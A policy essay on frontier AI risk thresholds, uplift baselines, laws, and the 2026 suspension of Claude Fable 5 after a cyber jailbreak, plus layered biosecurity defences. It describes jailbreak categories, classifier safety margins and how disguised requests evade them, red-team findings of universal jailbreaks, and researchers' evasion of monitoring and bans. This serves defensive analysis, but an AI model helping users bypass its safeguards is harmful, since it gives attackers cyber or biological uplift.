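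On May 26, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier text was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic regarded the change as a clarification. Under the new text, a model crosses the threshold only if it can replace a specialist whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model can greatly help an expert team without doing that, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 is close to this case, since the company thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the April version of the threshold.

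The new wording is defensible because any good research tool helps experts to some extent, and replacing a scarce specialist is a clearer standard than "significant help". But changing a definition shortly before applying it invites suspicion, which a company could reduce by publishing its judgement under both versions.

Anthropic announced the next versions on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company again judged that the model hadn't reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main evidence, an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem. In the part on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without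 the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but describes such judgements as "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have changed the outcome. The question is fair, because the increase from 8.4 days to 15 is large and the results don't show whether the threshold is 20 days, 100 days, or something not measured in days.

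OpenAI has gone further in cybersecurity. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, then announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical for the unfinished Astra model. By the time it launched GPT-6 Astra, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

The evidence was more direct than anything available in biology, because testers can let a model attack real software in a closed environment. Experts found that Astra, without its safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-defended browsers. It also found and used two unknown flaws during a test meant to measure how well it exploited known ones. OpenAI restricted the model at launch so that it would help defenders review and repair code but refuse more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. OpenAI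 planned to relax these restrictions for defenders through a separate programme.

The Critical cyber threshold doesn't include an actor or a baseline, so it isn't really an uplift threshold. If a model can carry out an attack from a general instruction, the user's skill matters much less, so the safeguards have to work against anyone with an account.

### Should companies wait for proof?

All these companies have applied safeguards before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 in 2025, and in 2026 it put broad biological safeguards on Fable 5 even though it judged the model below CB-2. Before OpenAI had decided whether Astra crossed its cyber threshold, it paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's agentic uses for risky actions.

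Adding safeguards before a threshold is confirmed makes sense when unnecessary safeguards would block some homework questions but a lack of needed ones could contribute to an epidemic. OpenAI's framework requires protection at the Critical level during development, so a company that spent two months confirming the level would have spent that time developing a dangerous model without the protection it needed.

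But early action also makes thresholds less informative. If a company adds safeguards below the threshold whenever it has concerns, outsiders can't hold it to anything until it crosses the threshold, and the company also decides whether it has. The threshold then works more like a deadline for safeguards, which is still useful as long as the company doesn't move it.

A finding of "not crossed" is also easier to support with evidence. No company can ethically test whether its model would help someone make and release a weapon, so it has to test parts of the process. It would need strong evidence about nearly every part to show that a model has crossed CB-2, but it can conclude that the model hasn't by pointing to one part where the model still does badly, and there will usually be one. Even an honest company may do this. Anthropic (2026) made a similar admission in February about its threshold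 for automated AI research, saying it had become harder to rule out that a model had crossed it without relying on more subjective assessments than the company would like.

Some critics want intermediate levels for this reason. To use illustrative numbers, a company might commit to extra safeguards once a model saves an expert team more than 20 working days on a set exercise, or once specialists need to correct fewer than two serious errors per plan. Companies can measure such things now, and a company whose model passed an agreed level would have to explain itself if it didn't act. Microsoft's Medium level shows that a policy can include such an early step.

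Intermediate levels are weak because they don't measure the danger itself. A model could save weeks of reading without bringing anyone closer to a weapon, and the resulting safeguards would then block useful research for little benefit. A fixed number can also be badly chosen, as the fivefold criterion was. Anthropic gave up its prespecified tests in October 2024 partly because they could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and because its best tests kept changing. Even so, a published number seems better than none if the company can override it with a public explanation, which would be short when the number was mistaken.

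### What should the model be compared with?

Uplift depends on the baseline, which changes as new AI models become available. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success without AI, and three successive models raise it to 2%, 4% and 8%. If a company compares each model with the tools already available, including the previous model, it will find only a twofold uplift each time and never reach a fivefold threshold. If it instead uses the world before AI as the baseline, the third model's uplift is eightfold, which exceeds the threshold.

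OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline for CB-2 avoid this problem. The Frontier Model Forum supports a fixed year for the same reason, but warns that it may become too inflexible as the world changes. By 2030, a comparison with 2021 could show that nearly every chatbot gives dangerous uplift, even if people could get the same help from an open-weight model on a laptop. Strict safeguards on one more chatbot would then greatly burden its users while protecting hardly anyone.

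Governments and vaccine makers need to measure uplift against a fixed year, while a company deciding whether to protect one more model needs to measure it against today's tools. Anthropic's current policy tries to use both comparisons. The company has promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small because rivals offer similar help. If it relies heavily on that marginal argument to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. This requirement is useful because it makes the argument harder to use as an excuse, which will become more tempting as rival models improve.

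### What the laws require

Company policies came first, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws borrow the idea of a threshold but define the harm differently.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose such a risk, but the law doesn't specify what those thresholds should be.

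"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, whereas the company thresholds for novices concern how much difference the help makes. In Amazon's study, the model gave expert-level help in all four fields but material uplift in only one. California's definition comes closer to the company thresholds by requiring that the model contribute materially to the harm. It also makes an exception for information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A company can't use that exception by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, so California in effect compares the model's help with what people could get without AI.

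New York's RAISE Act is likely to add little to this, because the amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect at the start of 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers risks from models that make it significantly easier for malicious people to carry out attacks with such weapons, or that significantly increase the damage they could do. It has a similar provision for cyberattacks. The Code doesn't limit these risks to novices, and a model might well help experts do more damage. Companies that sign have to define measurable tiers of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, which should keep a company from running out of thresholds as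 its models become more dangerous.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the Code singles out. OpenAI (2026) says its *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly keeps its own plain-language meaning of "catastrophic risk" and addresses California's definition elsewhere.

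SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives their voluntary promises some legal weight. How much weight depends on how precisely the company words those promises. A regulator could show fairly easily that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but would have much more trouble showing that a 2.5-fold uplift was "significant" if the company had never defined the word numerically.

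## When is a safeguard strong enough, and when should a bypass force a model's withdrawal?

If companies could release only models that nobody can jailbreak, they would probably release none. A more realistic standard requires safeguards to keep expected harm below a limit the company sets in advance. To show that it meets this standard, a company can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it.

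### A safety case for misuse safeguards

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and five colleagues, three of them at the UK AI Security Institute, work through such an argument for an imaginary company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The company first measures how much effort a bypass takes. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers who earn bonuses for success try to get the model to answer them. The company records how many requests each red-teamer has got answered after each hour of work. A second team estimates how long a banned user needs to open a new account, and the company adds that time to its measure of effort.

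The next step turns effort into deterrence. Someone who makes Q useful requests a day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r requests. With the safeguards on, the same person also spends some time, E(r), evading them. Clymer and colleagues assume that this person reaches the same chance of success, but later:

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

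Some attackers will give up before then. Suppose that a people make an attempt each year and that each success does damage D. If p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist, the expected yearly damage is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The company calculates this for the protected model and for a world where it never released the model. The difference is the residual risk, and the company releases the model only if this risk is below the limit.

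Suppose that 100 novices a year start a project that nobody could finish without AI and that takes 60 days with an unprotected model. If 40 of them would keep working for 60 days and a tenth of those succeed, there are four successful attacks a year. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, and only 25 would keep working for 90 days, the number falls to 2.5 at the same success rate.

A universal jailbreak would undo most of this. If it takes seven hours to find, as one did in the UK institute's tests, and then works on every request, finding it adds less than a day to the project and hardly anyone gives up. Safeguards therefore deter novices mainly by repeatedly making them start again, so the imaginary company retrains its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. It also bans accounts, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

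### The weakest step

The weakest step is estimating how many people a safeguard would deter from the hours a bypass takes. Testers can measure those hours, but nobody has good data on how long people who want to cause mass harm would keep trying. If 38 of the 100 novices, instead of 25, would keep trying for 90 days, there would be 3.8 successful attacks a year. The safeguards would then prevent almost nothing, even though the red-teamers' results were the same. Righetti's estimates of how long people would persist are among the few that exist, and they are very uncertain.

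Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. That seems right, mainly because a company that uses it has to write down its guesses, which other people can then dispute.

The argument also covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Professional red-teamers are better at jailbreaking than most such people, so the time they take is a cautious estimate of how long a novice would need. A company can't assume the same about state hackers, who may be as good as its red-teamers and can keep trying for years. It would need a separate argument that its model adds little to what those hackers can already do.

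The safety case includes a rule for withdrawing a model. The company keeps testing after release, and if it finds that the risk is heading above the limit, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, but they checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A month would be far too long for an attack that takes days, as many cyberattacks do, and they leave that problem open. A cybersecurity bypass led to Claude Fable 5 being taken offline.

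### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted defenders. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government hadn't objected. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday night about a bypass its researchers had found. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

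At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat, according to the company's side. Anthropic didn't comply, and at about 5:30 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model without a licence. Harvard Law Review identifies this as an "is informed" requirement, which lets the department impose export controls on a single company by private letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

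The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic had to promise to search its models for weaknesses, involve officials in later releases and tell them about any malicious use it found.

### What each side said

Government officials told the press that the bypass had opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If so, anyone with an account could have used abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Officials also thought the company had brushed off their concerns, which a source close to Anthropic denies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress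 that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also said "It wasn't based on a phone call", and that other agencies had not conducted a review and did not need to.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she seems to be the only outside expert who had read it. She found that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and had needed several manual steps to turn the results into something they could run. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thinks nobody can remove the ability in question without making the model worse at repairing software.

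Several of the most important facts come only from Anthropic.

| Claim | Who makes it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws | Anthropic, from its own tests | Moussouris says that other leading models would find them, but reports no tests |
| Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report | Anthropic alone | None |
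| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone | Commerce's AI testing centre tested the classifier, but the figure is Anthropic's |
| Government testers consider the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, describing the testers' view | The government lifted the controls |
| The bypass opened Mythos's full cyber abilities | Government officials | Anthropic denies it, and Moussouris's account of the report doesn't support it |

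Moussouris isn't fully independent, since Anthropic chose her, but she has also criticised the company's repair. The open letter against the controls is weaker evidence about the bypass. Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 security experts had signed it within days, but Moussouris says they hadn't read Amazon's report.

### How a safety margin works

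Anthropic classed Amazon's bypass as minor, meaning that it mostly reached requests in the safety margin. If a classifier scored each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and truly harmful requests scored 70 or more, a company could block only those. Anthropic in effect sets the line lower, say at 50, and for Fable 5 it set the line lower still, say at 40. The safety margin for Fable 5 would then be the requests scoring between 40 and 70, which are blocked even though they are probably harmless.

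Now suppose a jailbreak disguises requests well enough to lower their scores by 20 points. A harmless request that scored 55 falls to 35 and gets an answer, but a harmful one that scored 75 falls to 55, so the classifier still blocks it. This would be a minor jailbreak, but without the margin the same disguise would have let the harmful request through. A disguise that brought one kind of harmful request below 40 would be a narrow harmful jailbreak, and one that did so for a whole class of harmful requests would be universal.

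The categories are open to interpretation. Anthropic also counts a jailbreak as minor if it sometimes gets a model to answer ambiguous requests. Its June 12 statement mentioned only that Fable 5 had found flaws, but on June 30 it acknowledged that the model had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should refuse classes exploit development as high-risk. Such code can also help a defender check that a repair works, and it gave attackers nothing new if Haiku 4.5 could write it too. But someone who doubted Anthropic's tests could reasonably call the jailbreak narrow and harmful.

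The repair made the margin wider still. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that the routine coding and debugging it interrupts is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right about that, the repair kept very little from attackers. It was worth much more if the officials were right about what the bypass unlocked. (Anthropic has since narrowed the margin in biology.)

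### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The security industry has long had a common score for software flaws but none for jailbreaks. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | Greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
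| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The graders can raise the level if, for example, nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

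On this scale, the hypothetical jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would have scored highly for capability gain in December 2021, but it would get CJS-0 today because other tools can now do the same. The scale is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, since blocking that jailbreak today would prevent nothing. Amazon's bypass would also get CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, however easy it was to use.

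Whoever chooses the baseline can therefore strongly influence the result. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week and testers jailbreak both. If each company counts the other's model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks get CJS-0, although nobody could have had that ability a month earlier. One remedy would be to count only tools that provide the ability without a jailbreak, and to have somebody other than the developer keep the list. Amazon's bypass would still get CJS-0 under that rule, because Anthropic says the other models needed no bypass to find the flaws.

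Adding the scores also tends to understate the danger from skilled adversaries. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, a well-known trick that helped slightly with many tasks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that gave one expert group the model's full abilities, but took great skill to use, would score only 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. The graders could raise the secret technique's level, but they wouldn't have to.

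A developer should make the first assessment, because it knows its model best and may have only hours to act. Its assessment shouldn't be final, because a high score could cost it a great deal of revenue. The ban on lowering a level offers little protection when the developer chooses the scores, including a zero that ends the process. The other parties to the Fable dispute also had interests. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic and its own models to sell, and the Pentagon had already named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they disagreed publicly about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could rescore serious cases from the same evidence within a few days.

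The draft scale also doesn't tie any level to withdrawing a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to disable power grids, Anthropic promises only to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately.

### GPT-5.6 went ahead

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government had asked OpenAI to delay the wider release, apparently over similar cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, after what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "many changes" that followed talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

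By then, the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected to find more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives several reasons for releasing the model anyway. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block those jailbreaks. The institute's testers had also had advantages that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the safety policy and instant feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI could still catch attackers by monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns, and could ban them. It also thought that broad access would help defenders more than attackers, because the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, and couldn't complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself.

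The last reason matters most because it would hold even if every safeguard failed, but it applies mainly to the worst disasters. OpenAI also wants to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets, and it acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 made significant gains in the skills such attacks require.

OpenAI's reasoning also suggests that universal jailbreaks are worse than the narrow kind Amazon found. OpenAI is less worried about narrow jailbreaks because a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would face a rapidly growing amount of work. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle, and some of the institute's universal jailbreaks kept working through long tasks.

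### One rule for both models

Some of the difference in treatment was reasonable. The institute found its jailbreaks before GPT-5.6's public release, which gave OpenAI time to respond, while Amazon's jailbreak worked on a model that was already public. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials were entitled to consider a company's attitude because it affects how quickly the company will fix a weakness, but that attitude doesn't change what an attacker can do with a bypass.

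The table shows what three possible rules would have required.

| Withdraw or withhold a model if | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone has a working bypass | Suspended | Not released |
| Anyone has a universal jailbreak that still works | Stays available | Waits for repairs, and is withdrawn if another appears |
| A bypass gives attackers a serious new ability that they could use before the developer blocks it | Stays available if Anthropic's tests are right; suspended if the officials were right | Waits until new tests or a damage estimate show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
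| What happened | Suspended for 18 days | Limited preview for 13 days, then released |

The first rule is unworkable. Anthropic said the rule would essentially halt all new releases by leading companies, and the UK institute has broken every system it tested, which suggests that Anthropic was hardly exaggerating. The second is easy to apply but ignores what a model can do, so it would force the withdrawal of a harmless model with a universal jailbreak while a dangerous one with a narrow jailbreak stayed available. The third is the best because it follows the logic of the safety case.

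Under the third rule, the decision on Fable 5 would have depended on whether weaker models could do what Amazon's report described. Government testers could have checked this quickly by running the same cases on those models. In the meantime, Anthropic could have sent all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which would have contained the danger without cutting off everyone who used Fable 5 for something else. The bypass was also a poor reason to suspend Mythos 5, because its vetted users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block.

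OpenAI's repairs dealt only with the jailbreaks that the institute had already found. Under the third rule, OpenAI would also have needed either another round in which the same testers took much longer to find a jailbreak, or a numerical estimate showing that the damage would stay below a stated limit even with a working jailbreak. A consistent rule would therefore probably have kept Fable 5 available and required more evidence before GPT-5.6's release. The conclusion about Fable 5 depends on tests that only Anthropic has described.

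A rule that is too strict could also mean that fewer weaknesses are discovered and reported. OpenAI gave the UK institute unusually deep access, which presumably helped it find more jailbreaks. If any single jailbreak could have stopped the release, OpenAI would have had a reason to give the testers less access. Amazon's researchers might also have hesitated to report a bypass that could shut down a product their company had invested in.

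## What can stop the people whom a model's safeguards do not?

Someone who gets past a model's safeguards still has to obtain materials, make the weapon work and avoid arrest, and the target may be able to limit the damage. The usual response to a skilled adversary is therefore to add other kinds of barriers, so that a person who defeats one will probably fail at another. This helps less if the people who can defeat one barrier can also defeat the others.

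### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack and each of three barriers lets 20% of them through. If the failures are independent, 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or eight people, get past all three. But if the same 200 people have the skill or money to defeat every barrier, all 200 get through, and the second and third barriers stop no one else.

Real attackers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are skilled and have an 80% chance of passing each barrier, while the other 900 have about a 13% chance. Each barrier on its own would still let through 20% of the 1,000 on average, but about 53 people would now get past all three, and 51 of them would be skilled. Testing the barriers separately therefore wouldn't reveal the problem.

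In August 2026, analysts at RAND led by Steph Guerra published a plan for nine layers of defence against AI-assisted biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) lists the plan's four aims as managing access to dangerous information, cutting off materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attacks. The analysts sorted attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual to a state with science almost as advanced as America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the analysts concluded that defenders may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state.

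That is a sensible way to choose barriers, because a new one is most useful against skilled adversaries if getting past it requires something they don't already have. The table shows three advantages that could each defeat several barriers at once.

| Attacker's advantage | Barriers it can defeat together | Barriers it mostly leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Another capable model with weaker safeguards | One company's filters, monitoring, account bans and identity checks | DNA screening, vaccines, software patches, deterrence |
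| A trusted job in a biology laboratory | Identity checks, checks on DNA customers, control of materials | Vaccines, disease detection, criminal investigation |
| A state's money and laboratories | Account bans, identity checks, removal of training data, DNA screening, control of materials | Vaccines, disease detection, software patches, deterrence |

### Monitoring and the five September cases

The best public evidence on monitoring comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Five of its cases involve scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons.

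| Work | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests | Later, help with editing the research documents |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Allowed it | A complete draft in about an hour |
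| A catalogue of venom toxins and software to design new ones | Largely allowed it | Help with building both |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national programme | Largely allowed it | Help with the research and progress reports |

The chikungunya case is the clearest example of how monitoring can work. A classifier blocked the application, and Anthropic's staff investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company says less about how it noticed the other four cases, though all involved people who had concealed their location. It banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its location rules, which a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country wouldn't have broken.

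Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It established that their work was dual use and that most of them had links to state or military institutions, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also help someone create a dangerous strain. The scientists may not know how others will use their work. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, therefore goes further than the evidence, and so does Andrew Weber's view that the cases showed state-sponsored weapons developers at work.

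By Anthropic's account, none of the five cases depended on a clever jailbreak. The scientists used a weaker model, went to another company's model, or asked for help that the classifiers allowed. Anthropic designed those classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so they did little to stop experts working on new toxins. The classifiers did limit the bird flu researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with models that Anthropic considers incapable of expert-level biology. That is some evidence that safeguards can reduce a skilled person's uplift without stopping the work, although the estimate of uplift is Anthropic's own.

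The bans had much less effect. Anthropic closed the accounts linked to the chikungunya platform in May, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began sending sensitive biology questions to other companies' models, and the chikungunya research continued. Anthropic also banned a group in Yemen that was using Claude to develop guided rockets, but the group had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. A ban is a bigger obstacle for a lone person with one identity and no reseller. Against an organised group, a ban's main value may be the information it produces, which Anthropic says it shared with authorities and other AI companies.

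Monitoring also requires a company to read and keep conversations, most of them innocent. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. The chikungunya platform had hidden its users' questions by using a service that keeps no records. Ending such services would make monitoring more effective, but hospitals and drug companies have good reasons to want them. Anthropic points out that the researcher in the fifth case disclosed secrets that could help defenders, but an honest company's secrets would be just as visible.

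### Trusted access for professionals

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. A classifier often can't tell from a technical question whether someone wants a painkiller or a poison, but a company can ask who the person is, who employs them and what the project is for.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for such checks that NTI published in January 2026. The framework has four levels of risk and specifies how to verify the user, the institution and the project at each. The checks also depend on whether people use a tool on the developer's server or receive a full copy. A developer that runs the tool itself can notice unusual patterns of questions, demand more proof of identity, and refuse to continue.

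These checks should stop nearly all novices, because a scientific career is much harder to fake than an account. States can get around them more easily by supplying real scientists from real institutions. A trusted insider can apply too, and Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, would presumably have qualified.

Such insiders seem to be very rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people with the skills for a biological attack don't necessarily want to carry one out. Righetti estimates that if a company gave access to 10,000 laboratory biologists with PhDs, and its vetting excluded no one dangerous, one of them would try to start an epidemic about every 330 years. The estimate is very uncertain and leaves out people working for states, but it suggests that the risk from lone insiders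 is small enough to accept, especially if the company keeps monitoring the people it gives access to.

The burden on honest researchers may be a bigger problem. Vetting takes time and could shut out students, small laboratories and scientists in countries that a company doesn't serve. Researchers have already resisted limits on access. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, only through a web server. After scientists criticised this, the company released the code and let noncommercial researchers request the model's parameters.

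### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Moonshot left hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the developers of Evo 1, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out some data on viruses. Evo 1's parameters are public, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that other researchers then trained it on the missing data, which made it significantly better at predicting traits such as how severe a disease a virus causes.

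Most novices would have neither the missing data nor the ability to train a model on them, but a specialist laboratory might have both. University researchers therefore proposed in *Science* in February 2026 that governments restrict access to the riskiest new data. Their plan has five tiers, and approved users could analyse the most sensitive data in a secure system without downloading them. The plan would cover only a small share of new data, which limits the burden on science. It can't do much about data that are already public.

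Removing knowledge from chatbots would also not affect specialised design tools. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) argues that these tools matter most for designing biological molecules, so stronger safeguards on the leading general models probably won't prevent biological threats. In 2022, about one in a thousand proteins that scientists designed to attach to a chosen target worked. By 2025 about half did, so a small team could make progress that was previously impossible for it. This is a good reason not to rely on chatbot safeguards alone, but a weaker reason to neglect them, because a novice may need a chatbot's help to use the specialised tools at all.

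### DNA orders and materials

Kaelber thinks AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that nobody can use it to manufacture a virus without vital supplies. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the requested sequence. These checks probably depend less on a model's safeguards than any other barrier to making a biological weapon does, since skill at jailbreaking doesn't get an order approved. They should stop many novices, because novices have no recognised laboratory to order for. An expert with a legitimate job is more likely to pass the customer check, and a state can make its own DNA.

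AI could make the two barriers less independent. Most DNA screening compares orders with a list of known dangerous sequences, so it may miss an unfamiliar sequence that does the same thing. AI-redesigned proteins have already got past screening software this way, though Microsoft and its partners later fixed the software. Someone with a capable design tool might therefore use the same skills to design a threat and to get it past screening. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend judging each sequence by what it would do, which should help but is harder than matching it to a list.

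The legal backing for screening is also weak. In the United States, the two main sets of screening guidelines are voluntary, and federal law mostly regulates people who possess listed pathogens and toxins. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a new policy covers federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else. Voluntary screening has the same problem as uneven safeguards on AI models, because a skilled attacker only has to find one supplier that doesn't screen its orders. Laboratories can also bypass the suppliers' checks by making their own DNA with small machines, most of which fall outside US export controls.

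A US law couldn't bind suppliers abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening rules. States could evade stronger rules, but the rules would still be worth having because they would make a successful jailbreak much less useful to everyone else.

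### Vaccines, disease detection and software patches

A vaccine works equally well whether a novice or a state released the virus. Defences of this kind reduce the damage from a successful attack, so they are the best protection against people who can defeat every earlier barrier. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to test wastewater across the country and use genetic sequencing that can find pathogens nobody was specifically looking for. If infections doubled every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner would mean starting the response with one-sixteenth as many people infected.

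Kaelber sees the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses as the cornerstone of defence, since AI is better at altering existing viruses than at inventing new ones. This ability would also protect people against natural epidemics, so the money spent on it wouldn't be wasted if no attack came. But Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, warn that physical defences don't improve as quickly as AI. Pandemic defences would also do much less against a toxin, which doesn't spread from person to person.

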